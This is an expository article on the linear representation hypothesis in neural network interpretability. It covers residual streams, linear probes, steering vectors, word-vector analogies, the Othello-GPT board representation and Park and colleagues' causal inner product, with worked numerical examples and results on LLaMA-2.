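# The linear representation hypothesis: concepts, behaviours and reasoning as directions in neural networks

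## Activations, concepts and directions

A neural network turns a sentence or a picture into long lists of numbers. Each list is a vector, meaning a point or an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a concept such as "this text is in French" corresponds to one direction in that space. The idea took shape in work on word meanings in 2013, and since about 2022 it has become a common working assumption in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Most of the research concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

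### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's LLaMA-2, used in many of the experiments on this subject, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A program picks a token and appends it to the text, and the model runs again.

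Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers. A transformer starts with a stored vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the text, and each layer updates the vector at every token position. In each layer, attention carries information from one position to another, and then a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation.

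The layers do not replace the vector they receive. They add to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The vector at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. (The equation leaves out a normalising step that mainly rescales the vector.) Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each part of a layer takes weighted sums of the stream's entries as input and adds its result back, so whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

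No single entry of the residual stream has a special status. One could rotate the whole space, rotate the model's weights to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the hidden units inside an MLP are different because a nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, which singles out the individual axes. Nothing singles out the axes of the residual stream, so we should expect a concept there to be a combination of many entries.

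After the last layer, the vector at the final position has to yield a prediction. Call it the context embedding, λ(x), where x is the text so far. Each token y in the vocabulary also has a fixed unembedding vector, γ(y). Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write the rule that joins them as

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

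The dot product λ(x) · γ(y) is the token's score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, which makes them all positive, and dividing each result by the total over the vocabulary, which makes them sum to one. A token that scores 2 points above another is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely, regardless of the other tokens' scores. The formula describes only the final vector. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) warn against using theorems based on it to justify claims about earlier layers, where much of the experimental work is done.

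### Dot products and angles

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Suppose an activation has just two entries, h = (2, 1), and consider the direction d = (0.6, 0.8). The length of a direction doesn't matter, so it is convenient to set it to 1, as here (0.36 + 0.64 = 1). The dot product is h · d = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Because d has length 1, this is also the size of the projection of h onto d, which is how far h extends along the line through d. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine of the angle between them. The length of h is √5 ≈ 2.24, so the cosine is about 0.89. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, −1 means that they point opposite ways, and 0 means that they are orthogonal, or at right angles.

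The direction e = (0.8, −0.6) is orthogonal to d, since 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The projection of h onto e is 1, so h = 2d + 1e. If d stands for "French rather than English" and e for "female rather than male", adding 3d to h changes the language without changing the sex. The result is (3.8, 3.4), whose reading along d has risen from 2 to 5 while its reading along e is still 1. But a concept along f = (1, 0), whose cosine with d is 0.6, is also affected. Its reading rises by 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, from 2 to 3.8. Orthogonality therefore matters for changing one concept without changing others. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually orthogonal directions, which is why many researchers suspect that models use nearly orthogonal ones (superposition).

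### Probes, steering vectors and differences in means

In this literature, a concept is a factor that can vary in the input or the output, such as language, grammatical number or whether the text mentions an animal. A feature is a property that the network represents, whether or not people have a name for it.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activation entries, w · h + b, whose weights a researcher fits on labelled examples to predict whether a concept is present. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for image classifiers and compared a probe to a thermometer, because it measures the network without influencing it. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, their probes misclassified 94% of images after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. A successful probe shows that a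 weighted sum can extract the information, but not that the network uses it. In a small network for handwritten digits, passing the images through layers with random, untrained weights reduced probe error from 8% to 2%. Probes also pick up correlated concepts. Park and colleagues note that if French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could also detect maleness.

A steering vector v is added to a model's activations h while the model runs, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) adds the vector at every step of text generation. If the output then shifts towards the target concept, that is causal evidence, which a probe alone cannot provide. Strong steering also changes much besides the target concept, so a fair test has to measure those changes too.

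The difference-in-means vector is the average activation on examples with a property minus the average on examples without it. The subtraction cancels whatever varies in the same way in both groups. A small number of examples may be enough; *When is Your LLM Steerable?* uses 50 synthetic texts of each kind. Ideally the two sets match in everything except the concept. When no matched examples exist, a common workaround is to subtract the average over the whole dataset instead, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes. The result can be used as a steering vector or as a direction to project onto.

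A probe and a difference in means for the same concept generally point in different directions, because a good probe discounts directions along which examples of the same class vary widely, while the difference in means ignores that variation. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a graded family of directions, from one that adjusts fully for the variation to the plain difference in means, and tested each for reading and steering in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. To compare the directions fairly, they set the steering strength so that each disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences equally. For both truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for reading. This pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and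 concept. "The direction" of a concept is therefore ambiguous, at least when angles are measured in the ordinary way.

### The origin in word vectors

The idea is older than the transformer. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, trained simple networks to predict either a word from its neighbours or the neighbours from the word. Training on a Google News corpus of about six billion tokens gave each word a vector, and the method became known by the name of its software, word2vec. In the best-known example, from the group's slightly earlier work, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". For this to work, the step from "man" to "woman" must be roughly parallel to the step from "king" to "queen". The difference between male and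 female would then correspond to a single direction, shared by both pairs of words.

Mikolov and colleagues tested word-vector arithmetic with 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar. For example, "biggest" minus "big" plus "small" should give "smallest". Synonyms counted as mistakes. In one comparison, their skip-gram model, which predicts neighbouring words from a given word, correctly answered 55% of the meaning questions and 59% of the grammar questions. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) gives another early example, in which "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closest to "Paris".

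Mikolov and colleagues mention in a parenthesis that their search for the nearest word skips the words in the question. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested the method without this exclusion. The nearest word was then the starting word, the one in the position of "king", in 93% of cases, and the word in the position of "woman" in another 5%. Even with the exclusion, some of the success had little to do with consistent directions. Skipping the arithmetic and returning the nearest neighbour of the starting word gave the right plural 70% of the time, because words like "banana" and "bananas" lie close together. Moving in the opposite direction to the correct one still scored 45% on plurals. Over all categories, though, the arithmetic beat the nearest-neighbour shortcut by 60% to 24%. Scores also depended on the choice of questions. Lee and colleagues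 recount that GloVe, another set of word vectors, reportedly reached 75% on analogy tests but fell below 30% on a larger and more varied one.

A flawed test leaves open whether the directions exist, so Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) tested for them more directly in *Analogies minus analogy test*. They compared the steps between true pairs, such as France to Paris and China to Beijing, with the steps between shuffled pairs, such as France to Beijing. Countries lie in one region of the space and capitals in another, so even shuffled steps run somewhat parallel. If "capital of" has its own direction, the true steps should be more parallel than the shuffled ones. They were in several standard sets of word vectors, but the agreement was usually so weak that adding one pair's step to the first word of another pair gave a result closer to that word than to the right answer. The regularity in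 word vectors is real, but weaker than the equation "king − man + woman = queen" suggests.

### The hypothesis in informal terms

Researchers have since moved from studying fixed word vectors to studying the activations of running models, where the vector for a word depends on everything before it. Informally, the linear representation hypothesis holds that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a model's representation space. Lee and colleagues counted the papers that use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" and found 11 new ones in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Veitch (2023), in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, called the hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom" and pointed out that people meant at least three things by it: parallel steps between word pairs, the success of probes, and the success of steering vectors. None of these obviously implies the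 others.

The hypothesis has practical appeal because it would largely reduce interpreting and controlling a language model, with its billions of unlabelled weights, to linear algebra. If the hypothesis holds, researchers can read a concept with one dot product, change it with one vector addition, and compare two concepts with a cosine. If the model instead stored each concept in its own nonlinear way, they would need separate methods for reading and changing each one.

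## What the hypothesis claims, and its weaker and stronger versions

The claim that networks represent concepts as directions could apply to some concepts or to all of them. It could also be about how a network encodes a concept in its activations, or about how researchers can read the concept from those activations. Papers often cite evidence for one of these claims to support another.

### Some features or all of them

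Lewis Smith's essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. On the weak version, some or many of the features a network uses are directions in its activation space. On the strong version, all, or at least the vast majority, are. Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thought the evidence for the weak version was already good. But examples of linear features, however many, are little evidence that the undiscovered ones are linear too.

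One proposed strategy for making AI safe is to list every feature in a model and check whether each is dangerous. This needs something close to the strong version, because the list would miss anything the model stores in another form. The weak version is enough for a researcher who only wants to find an example of a worrying feature.

Smith doubts the strong version partly because a system can act on knowledge that it doesn't explicitly represent anywhere, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit representation. One of Smith's examples is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible future positions. Suppose it prefers move A to move B because A did better over the whole search. The program must store its choice in some variable, but it may not have a variable for the reason. The strong version could therefore fail, but the example doesn't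 show that it fails in language models, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside one.

Even if the strong version is true, people may not be able to understand the features. For example, a network could use one direction as a counter, like those many computer programs use to track how often they have repeated a step. Someone looking at the texts that activate that direction might never work out what it was for. Smith therefore separates the strong version from monosemanticity, the assumption that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation.

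### Addition and scaling

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the paper that popularised the current wording of the hypothesis, describes a linear representation as a sum:

activation = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Here W₁ is the direction of feature 1 and x₁ is how strongly the feature is active. Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this definition conflated the idea that each feature is one-dimensional with the idea that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah considers the second idea much deeper and defines it by two properties, composition as addition and intensity as scaling.

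Composition as addition means that when two features occur together, the activation contains the sum of their vectors. The activation for a French text about a woman would contain the French vector plus the female vector. A network whose inputs are circles, triangles and squares in red, blue and green needs six directions if it composes by addition, one for each colour and one for each shape. It would violate composition as addition if it instead had nine orthogonal directions, one for each coloured shape. The step from "green circle" to "red circle" would then be orthogonal to the step from "green square" to "red square", and no single vector would turn green things red. A linear probe for "red" would still work perfectly by adding up the readings for red circles, red triangles and red squares, so a successful probe is not evidence of composition as addition.

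One could reply that the network is linear, with the nine coloured shapes as its features. *Toy Models of Superposition* concedes that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature.

Intensity as scaling means that a longer vector stands for more of the same thing. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that for properties like loudness or redness, the length tracks the degree of the property. For an object, or a property that is either present or absent, the length is better thought of as the strength of the evidence in the input, or how salient the object or property is for predicting the next token.

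*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes a possible violation, which it calls value-coding features. For example, a network might place the twelve months around a circle, with January at 0° and March at 60°, and use one coordinate to hold the cosine of the angle. March then has the value 0.5. Doubling it gives 1, which is January's value, rather than a more intense March. Doubling again gives 2, which belongs to no month.

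A circle of months or days can satisfy both of Olah's properties, addition and scaling, if moving around the circle changes the month or day and moving outwards from the centre strengthens it. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) counts such circles against the hypothesis because it takes the hypothesis to include the claim that features are one-dimensional. So the same finding can refute one version of the hypothesis but not another. Olah expects that most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, but that a failure of addition and scaling would send researchers "back to the drawing board".

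### Writing a feature and reading it

Olah also considered requiring that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity, up to some noise, but was not sure this belonged in the definition. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat it as a separate hypothesis, which they call linear accessibility. It holds that each feature has a probe vector whose dot product with the activation gives the feature's value to within a small error. They use "linear representation" for the sum of feature vectors described above.

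A feature's own vector is usually not the best probe for it. Suppose a network represents "cat" as the vector (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8). A text with a cat value of 2 and a happy value of 1 gives the activation (2.6, 0.8). Projecting this onto the cat vector gives 2.6, which is too high because the happy vector points partly the same way. The probe (1, −0.75) is orthogonal to the happy vector and gives 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, the correct value. For happiness, the probe (0, 1.25) gives the correct value of 1. Each probe has to be orthogonal to the other feature's vector, but the two feature vectors don't have to be orthogonal.

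Garg and colleagues prove that a feature's vector and its probe can be almost at right angles, while the vectors of different features all point in nearly the same direction. Such arrangements require long vectors. If the feature vectors and probes all have length close to 1, each feature's vector and probe must nearly coincide, and the vectors of different features must be nearly orthogonal. Whether the vectors in trained networks are short enough for this to hold is an empirical question.

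"Readable" also has a looser and a stricter sense. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) explains that the standard test requires only that a flat boundary separate the activations with a feature from those without it. The stricter test requires a weighted sum to return the feature's value with a small error on every input. If two features pass the stricter test, two neurons in the next MLP are enough to compute "both are present" or "at least one is present", and the results are also linearly readable. Linear storage would be useful to a network partly because the next layer can read such a feature in one step.

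### What a cosine between two directions means

A steering vector and a set of probe weights are both lists of numbers of the same length, and researchers often compare them by cosine similarity. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that the two are different kinds of object. They test this by changing the coordinates of the activation space and checking how each one changes.

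Let A be an invertible matrix that turns every activation h into Ah. Adding a steering vector v before the change has the same effect as adding Av after it, since A(h + v) = Ah + Av. So v becomes Av. To give the same reading as the original probe w, the new probe w′ must satisfy w′ · Ah = w · h for every h, so w′ = A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. If A stretches an axis, the steering vector's component along that axis grows and the probe's shrinks.

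For example, let v and w both be (1, 1), so that their cosine is 1. Stretching the second axis by a factor of 10 turns the steering vector into (1, 10) and the probe into (1, 0.1). Their dot product is still 2, so steering changes the probe's output by the same amount as before, but their cosine has fallen to about 0.2. Stretching can also change the cosine between two steering vectors. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but after the same stretch they become (1, 10) and (1, −10), whose cosine is −0.98.

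A cosine requires an inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. The usual dot product is one such rule, but the claim that a concept corresponds to a direction does not determine which rule to use. Some evidence does not require an inner product. If the steps from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman" are exactly equal, they remain equal under every invertible linear map. If they are only roughly parallel, how close they are to parallel depends on the inner product.

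Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims. Stating any one of them requires specifying which changes of coordinates leave the representation essentially the same. If only rotations and uniform rescalings do, cosines are meaningful, including those between probes and steering vectors, because a rotation matrix A equals its inverse transpose A⁻ᵀ and so transforms both in the same way. Lengths, including the strength of a steering vector, are meaningful only if the scale is also fixed. If arbitrary stretches are allowed too, neither angles nor lengths describe the representation itself.

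A transformer computes how much one token attends to another using the dot product of the first token's query vector and the second token's key vector. In ordinary attention, applying any invertible matrix to all the queries in a part of the model and its inverse transpose to all the keys there leaves the model's function unchanged. The angles between keys can change, so they are not a property of that function. Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored tokens according to the cosines between their keys. KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two versions of a model with identical outputs.

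This change to queries and keys doesn't affect the residual stream, where most of the directions in this literature are found, so it doesn't rule out using cosines there. One can also object that training produces one particular model, and that its angles are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but point out that anyone who wants to generalise must then show that the angles are stable across training runs. Park and colleagues instead choose an inner product explicitly, which lets them connect probes with steering vectors.

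### Why the decoder has to be simple

If a linear probe fails to find a concept, a more powerful decoder may still succeed. But an activation usually retains enough information to identify the input, so a sufficiently powerful decoder can compute almost any concept from it, even if the network does not.

Researchers might hope to avoid this problem by intervening on the network instead of just decoding its activations. In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might be running and looks for the algorithm's intermediate variables in the activations. An alignment map converts the activations into new coordinates and assigns some of those coordinates to each variable. The researcher then runs the network on two inputs, copies one variable's coordinates from one run into the other, converts the result back into activations, and checks whether the output changes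 as the algorithm predicts. The map is usually a rotation, which builds in the assumption that each variable occupies a linear subspace.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that the test is uninformative without this restriction, because under fairly mild assumptions a network that solves a task can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm for the same task. The main assumptions are that, at every layer, different inputs produce different activations and each possible output can be produced by some activation. Roughly, the map can identify the input from the activation, compute whatever the algorithm requires, and choose a new activation that produces the right answer.

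Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps in practice. In one task, a text introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and then Kristi gives something to someone. The language model has to continue the text with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm perfectly matched Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters even when their weights were random. It also matched the two smallest models after training, though less well, and these models never learn the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training, the most complex map scored nearly 100% from the start. The scores of linear maps followed the model's own accuracy much more closely.

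That pattern suggests that linear maps detect something the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues leaned towards this reading but could not formally justify it. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the maps may also have learned some of the task. Testing on different material may be a better safeguard. The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences.

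### The Othello board

Whether a network appears to support the hypothesis can depend heavily on which concept researchers look for, as happened with a small network that plays Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer called Othello-GPT, which was trained to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves without being told the rules or shown a board. Nonlinear probes could recover the state of the board from its activations, but linear probes could not, which looked like evidence against the hypothesis.

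The original probes classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were at most 75% accurate at this, compared with 98.7% for nonlinear probes and 62% for always guessing each square's most common state. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) instead labelled the discs "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. Linear probes then reached 99.6%.

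This is because the players alternate turns. If one direction stands for "mine rather than yours", a black disc has a positive reading on black's turns and a negative one on white's. A fixed weighted sum that correctly identifies black discs on one turn therefore labels them white on the next. A nonlinear probe can correct for this by reversing the reading according to whose turn it is.

Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the model used these directions. They added vectors to the residual stream to change the owner of a disc, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the intervention, its predictions had 2.72 errors on average, counting illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. Adding the vector reduced this to 0.10, about the same as the 0.12 from an earlier, more complicated method based on nonlinear probes. When they erased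 a disc instead, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

Being able to read the board with a linear probe does not by itself show that a model uses it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes could read the board in a one-layer Othello model, but the model did not use that information to choose its moves, while a four-layer model did. Evidence that models learn the board extends beyond Othello-GPT. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the board layout.

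### What could refute the hypothesis

The failed probe for black and white refuted the claim that Othello-GPT has a fixed direction for "this disc is black", but not the broader claim that the model stores the board linearly. The new labels also led to a new prediction, that adding the "mine" vector would change the model's moves in a specific way. That prediction came true, which is a reason not to dismiss the labels as a convenient excuse. Without such a test, changing the concept is as dangerous as using an unlimited decoder, because almost any nonlinear pattern becomes linear if one is free to redefine the feature afterwards.

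Lee and colleagues think the weak version is the hardest to refute, because whenever someone finds a nonlinear feature, a defender can reply that the hypothesis covers only some features and not that one. They propose that every claim should specify the model, the layer, the feature, the data and the acceptable error, and should state whether it concerns what can be read from the activations or what the model uses. For example, one could claim that after six layers of Othello-GPT, a linear probe can classify squares as mine, yours or empty in random legal games with at most 1% error. This claim is true, since the error is 0.4%. The same claim is false if the labels are black, white and empty, because the error is then about 25%.

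The strong version is easier to refute if it means that every feature is a direction. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, including small recurrent networks that store a token's position in concentric layers. But these don't settle Smith's version, that the "vast majority" of features are directions. Testing that would require counting a network's features without first assuming that they are directions, and nobody knows how to do this. In a reply to comments on the essay, Smith agreed that it is hard to design experiments that test the hypothesis in isolation. Stronger versions do seem to predict that methods for learning a dictionary of directions will settle on one definite set if the dictionary is large enough. In 2024, Smith knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models.

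Many papers cite the hypothesis only to justify using linear probes, steering vectors or learned dictionaries, without testing it. Lee and colleagues point out that the evidence these papers cite often concerns features and layers other than the ones they study. The papers' findings are still valid as observations about particular models, but a nonlinear method might have found more.

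## Two-way contrasts as directions

Park and colleagues precisely defined the three meanings of "linear representation" and proved how they relate for concepts with two values, such as male and female. They call the three senses subspace (parallel steps between word pairs), measurement (probes) and intervention (steering vectors). The intervention sense also requires that adding the vector leave other concepts unchanged. The proofs apply only to the final layer, where the score of token y is λ · γ(y), the dot product of the context embedding λ and the token's unembedding vector γ(y).

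### Concepts as pairs of words

Park and colleagues treat a concept as a variable that the context influences and that in turn influences the next word. They specify each concept by counterfactual pairs, words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "actor" and "actress". The concept's two values are ordered, so the direction for male⇒female is the opposite of the direction for female⇒male. They assume that the concept's value can be determined from the word alone.

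Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely whatever the value of the other. Male⇒female and English⇒French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word cannot be switched into both French and Russian at once. Separability depends only on which combinations are possible, so sex and language would still be separable if most French texts were about men.

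### From word pairs to a probe

Park and colleagues say that a concept has an unembedding representation γ̄ if, for every counterfactual pair of words, the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors is a positive multiple of γ̄. These differences can vary in length but must all point in the same direction.

A probe then follows directly from the softmax formula, because the total over the vocabulary cancels in the ratio of two probabilities:

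log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ · γ̄

The left-hand side is the log odds of "queen" over "king", and α is a positive number that depends on the length of the step. The log odds are therefore a weighted sum of the entries of λ, which is what a linear probe computes. The pair "roi" and "reine" may have a different α, but the weights point in the same direction. Because γ̄ comes from word pairs alone, it cannot pick up correlations between concepts in the texts, unlike a fitted probe.

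A toy model has two dimensions and four tokens: king (0, 0), queen (1, 0), roi (0, 1) and reine (1, 1). The male⇒female direction is (1, 0) and the English⇒French direction is (0, 1). In a context with embedding (−1, −2), the tokens' scores are 0, −1, −2 and −3. If the next word is either "king" or "queen", it is "queen" with probability 1/(1 + e) ≈ 27%. If the next word is either "king" or "roi", it is "roi" with probability about 12%.

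### What a steering vector has to do

Steering adds a vector to the context embedding, so Park and colleagues define the vector using pairs of contexts. Changing "He is the monarch of England," to "She is the monarch of England," should change the probabilities of male and female words, but not the probabilities for any concept separable from gender. A concept has an embedding representation, λ̄, if the difference between the two context embeddings is a positive multiple of λ̄ for every such pair.

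Adding cλ̄ to the context changes the log odds for any pair of words by c times the dot product of λ̄ with the step between them. For a target concept W, λ̄ must therefore satisfy two conditions:

λ̄ · γ̄_W > 0, and λ̄ · γ̄_Z = 0 for every concept Z that is separable from W.

The first condition makes "queen" more likely relative to "king", and "reine" relative to "roi". The second keeps the odds of "roi" over "king" constant. If there are enough separable concepts to fill the remaining dimensions, the two conditions determine the direction of λ̄.

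In the toy model, (1, 0) meets both conditions. Adding 3 · (1, 0) to the context gives (2, −2), which raises the probability of "queen" over "king" from 27% to 88%. The probability of "roi" over "king" stays at 12%. The probe and the steering vector are the same vector here only because of the coordinates chosen.

### Why training does not fix the angles

The training objective depends on the model's vectors only through the probabilities they produce. Multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A and every context embedding by A⁻ᵀ, as in the change of coordinates that Yao and colleagues use, leaves all the dot products unchanged, and so the probabilities too. The objective therefore has the same value for both versions of the vectors.

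Let A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], which turns (a, b) into (a + b, b). Its inverse transpose turns (a, b) into (a, b − a), so the context embedding (−1, −2) becomes (−1, −1). The table gives the new token vectors and their scores in this context before and after steering in two different directions.

| Token | New vector | Score | After adding 3 · (1, 0) | After adding 3 · (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
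| queen | (1, 0) | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| roi | (1, 1) | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| reine | (2, 1) | −3 | 3 | 0 |

The scores before steering are the same as in the old coordinates. But the male⇒female direction is now (1, 0) and the English⇒French direction is (1, 1), so the angle between them is 45° instead of 90°. The vector (1, 0) is still a correct probe for sex, but it is no longer a good steering vector. Adding 3 · (1, 0) raises the score for "queen" over "king" to 88% as before, but it also raises the score for "roi" over "king" from 12% to 73%. The correct steering direction is now (1, −1), and steering along it reproduces the scores from the old coordinates exactly.

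In contrast, parallel steps remain parallel. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved more generally in *All or None* that, under suitable conditions, linear properties hold either in all models that give the same probabilities or in none of them. One such property is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest".

### The causal inner product

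Training does not select an inner product, so Park and colleagues choose one that makes separable concepts orthogonal. Any inner product has the form ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric, positive definite matrix, and M = I gives the ordinary dot product. An inner product is causal if γ̄_WᵀMγ̄_Z = 0 whenever W and Z are separable.

Such a matrix also converts probes into steering vectors. The vector λ̄_W = Mγ̄_W has dot product γ̄_WᵀMγ̄_Z = 0 with γ̄_Z and a positive dot product with γ̄_W, so it meets the two conditions above.

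Finding M from the concepts themselves would require good estimates of a very large number of directions. Park and colleagues instead assume that the readings λ̄_W · γ and λ̄_Z · γ are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. For example, knowing that a word drawn at random from the vocabulary is French barely helps to predict whether it is female. The assumption doesn't extend to ordinary text, where sex and language may well be correlated.

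If d mutually separable concepts have directions that span the d-dimensional space, we can scale each direction to length 1 under M and use the scaled directions as the columns of a matrix G.

1. The columns are orthogonal and have length 1 under M, so GᵀMG = I. Therefore M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.
2. The steering vectors are the columns of MG. The covariance matrix of their readings across the vocabulary is GᵀM Cov(γ) MG. Uncorrelated readings make this matrix diagonal. Call it D⁻¹.
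3. By step 1, MG is the inverse of Gᵀ, so step 2 rearranges to Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ.
4. If D = I, then Cov(γ) = GGᵀ = M⁻¹, and so M = Cov(γ)⁻¹.

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how much each entry varies over the vocabulary and how the entries vary together. Anyone with the model's weights can compute it. The steering vector is then

λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄

In the toy model's new coordinates, Cov(γ) = [[0.5, 0.25], [0.25, 0.25]], and its inverse is [[4, −4], [−4, 8]]. Multiplying the inverse by the male⇒female direction (1, 0) gives (4, −4), which points along (1, −1), the correct steering direction. The causal inner product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 0, so the two concepts are orthogonal again.

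Using the causal inner product is equivalent to whitening the unembedding vectors, which means changing coordinates so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. In these coordinates, the causal inner product is the ordinary dot product, and a concept's probe and steering vector are the same.

Park and colleagues choose D = I for convenience and say that they have no principle for it. This choice assumes that every concept's reading has the same variance across the vocabulary. Requiring d concepts to be orthogonal leaves d numbers in M undetermined (4,096 for the model they tested). Changing these numbers doesn't affect the steering directions of the d concepts, but it changes other angles. In the toy model's original coordinates, the step from "king" to "reine" makes an angle of 45° with the step from "king" to "queen" if M = [[1, 0], [0, 1]], and 60° if M = [[1, 0], [0, 3]], although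 both matrices make sex and language orthogonal. A cosine of 0.5 or 0.7 between two related concepts therefore depends partly on the choice of D.

### Tests on LLaMA-2 and other models

Park and colleagues tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. They used 27 concepts, most of them grammatical, such as verb⇒past tense and noun⇒plural. The others included country⇒capital, male⇒female and four pairs of languages. For each concept, they used between 4 and 63 word pairs and estimated γ̄ as the average step across those pairs.

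They left each pair out of the average before projecting its step onto the result, because a step tends to align with an average that includes it. For comparison, they also projected the steps between 100,000 random pairs of words. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the counterfactual steps lay much further along the concept's direction than the random steps did. The exception was thing⇒part, which has pairs such as "bus" and "seats". This may be because a thing has many parts, so the pairs don't share a single contrast.

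Most concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, and the exceptions mostly made sense. The ten verb concepts overlapped with one another, as did the language pairs. Lower case⇒upper case overlapped with every language pair except French⇒Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules, while German capitalises all nouns. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* objects that whitening makes almost any directions nearly orthogonal in a space with this many dimensions, so the overlaps are more informative than the near-orthogonality.

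The ordinary dot product also worked fairly well in LLaMA-2, though it gave frequent⇒infrequent a large overlap with many unrelated concepts. In Google's Gemma-2B it did not capture the concepts' meanings at all, while the causal inner product still did. This difference could be because LLaMA-2's unembedding vectors are already close to white, meaning that they vary by similar amounts in all directions. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) found that this holds for most directions in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions.

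The directions also worked as probes on text. The French⇒Spanish direction, computed from 35 word pairs, separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male⇒female direction did not. This is good evidence for the link between the subspace and measurement senses, because the French⇒Spanish direction had not been fitted to any passages.

To test steering, Park and colleagues took 15 texts after which the model's most likely next word was "king", and added αλ̄ to the context embedding. The male⇒female vector raised the log odds of "queen" over "king" and left those of "King" over "king" almost unchanged. The lower case⇒upper case vector raised the log odds of "King" over "king" and left those of "queen" over "king" almost unchanged. The French⇒Spanish vector had little effect on either. The next table shows the most likely token for three of the texts as the strength of the male⇒female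 vector increases.

| Text | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long live the | king | Queen | queen | queen | queen |
| The prince matured and eventually became the | king | king | em | queen | queen |
| In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a | king | king | her | woman | woman |

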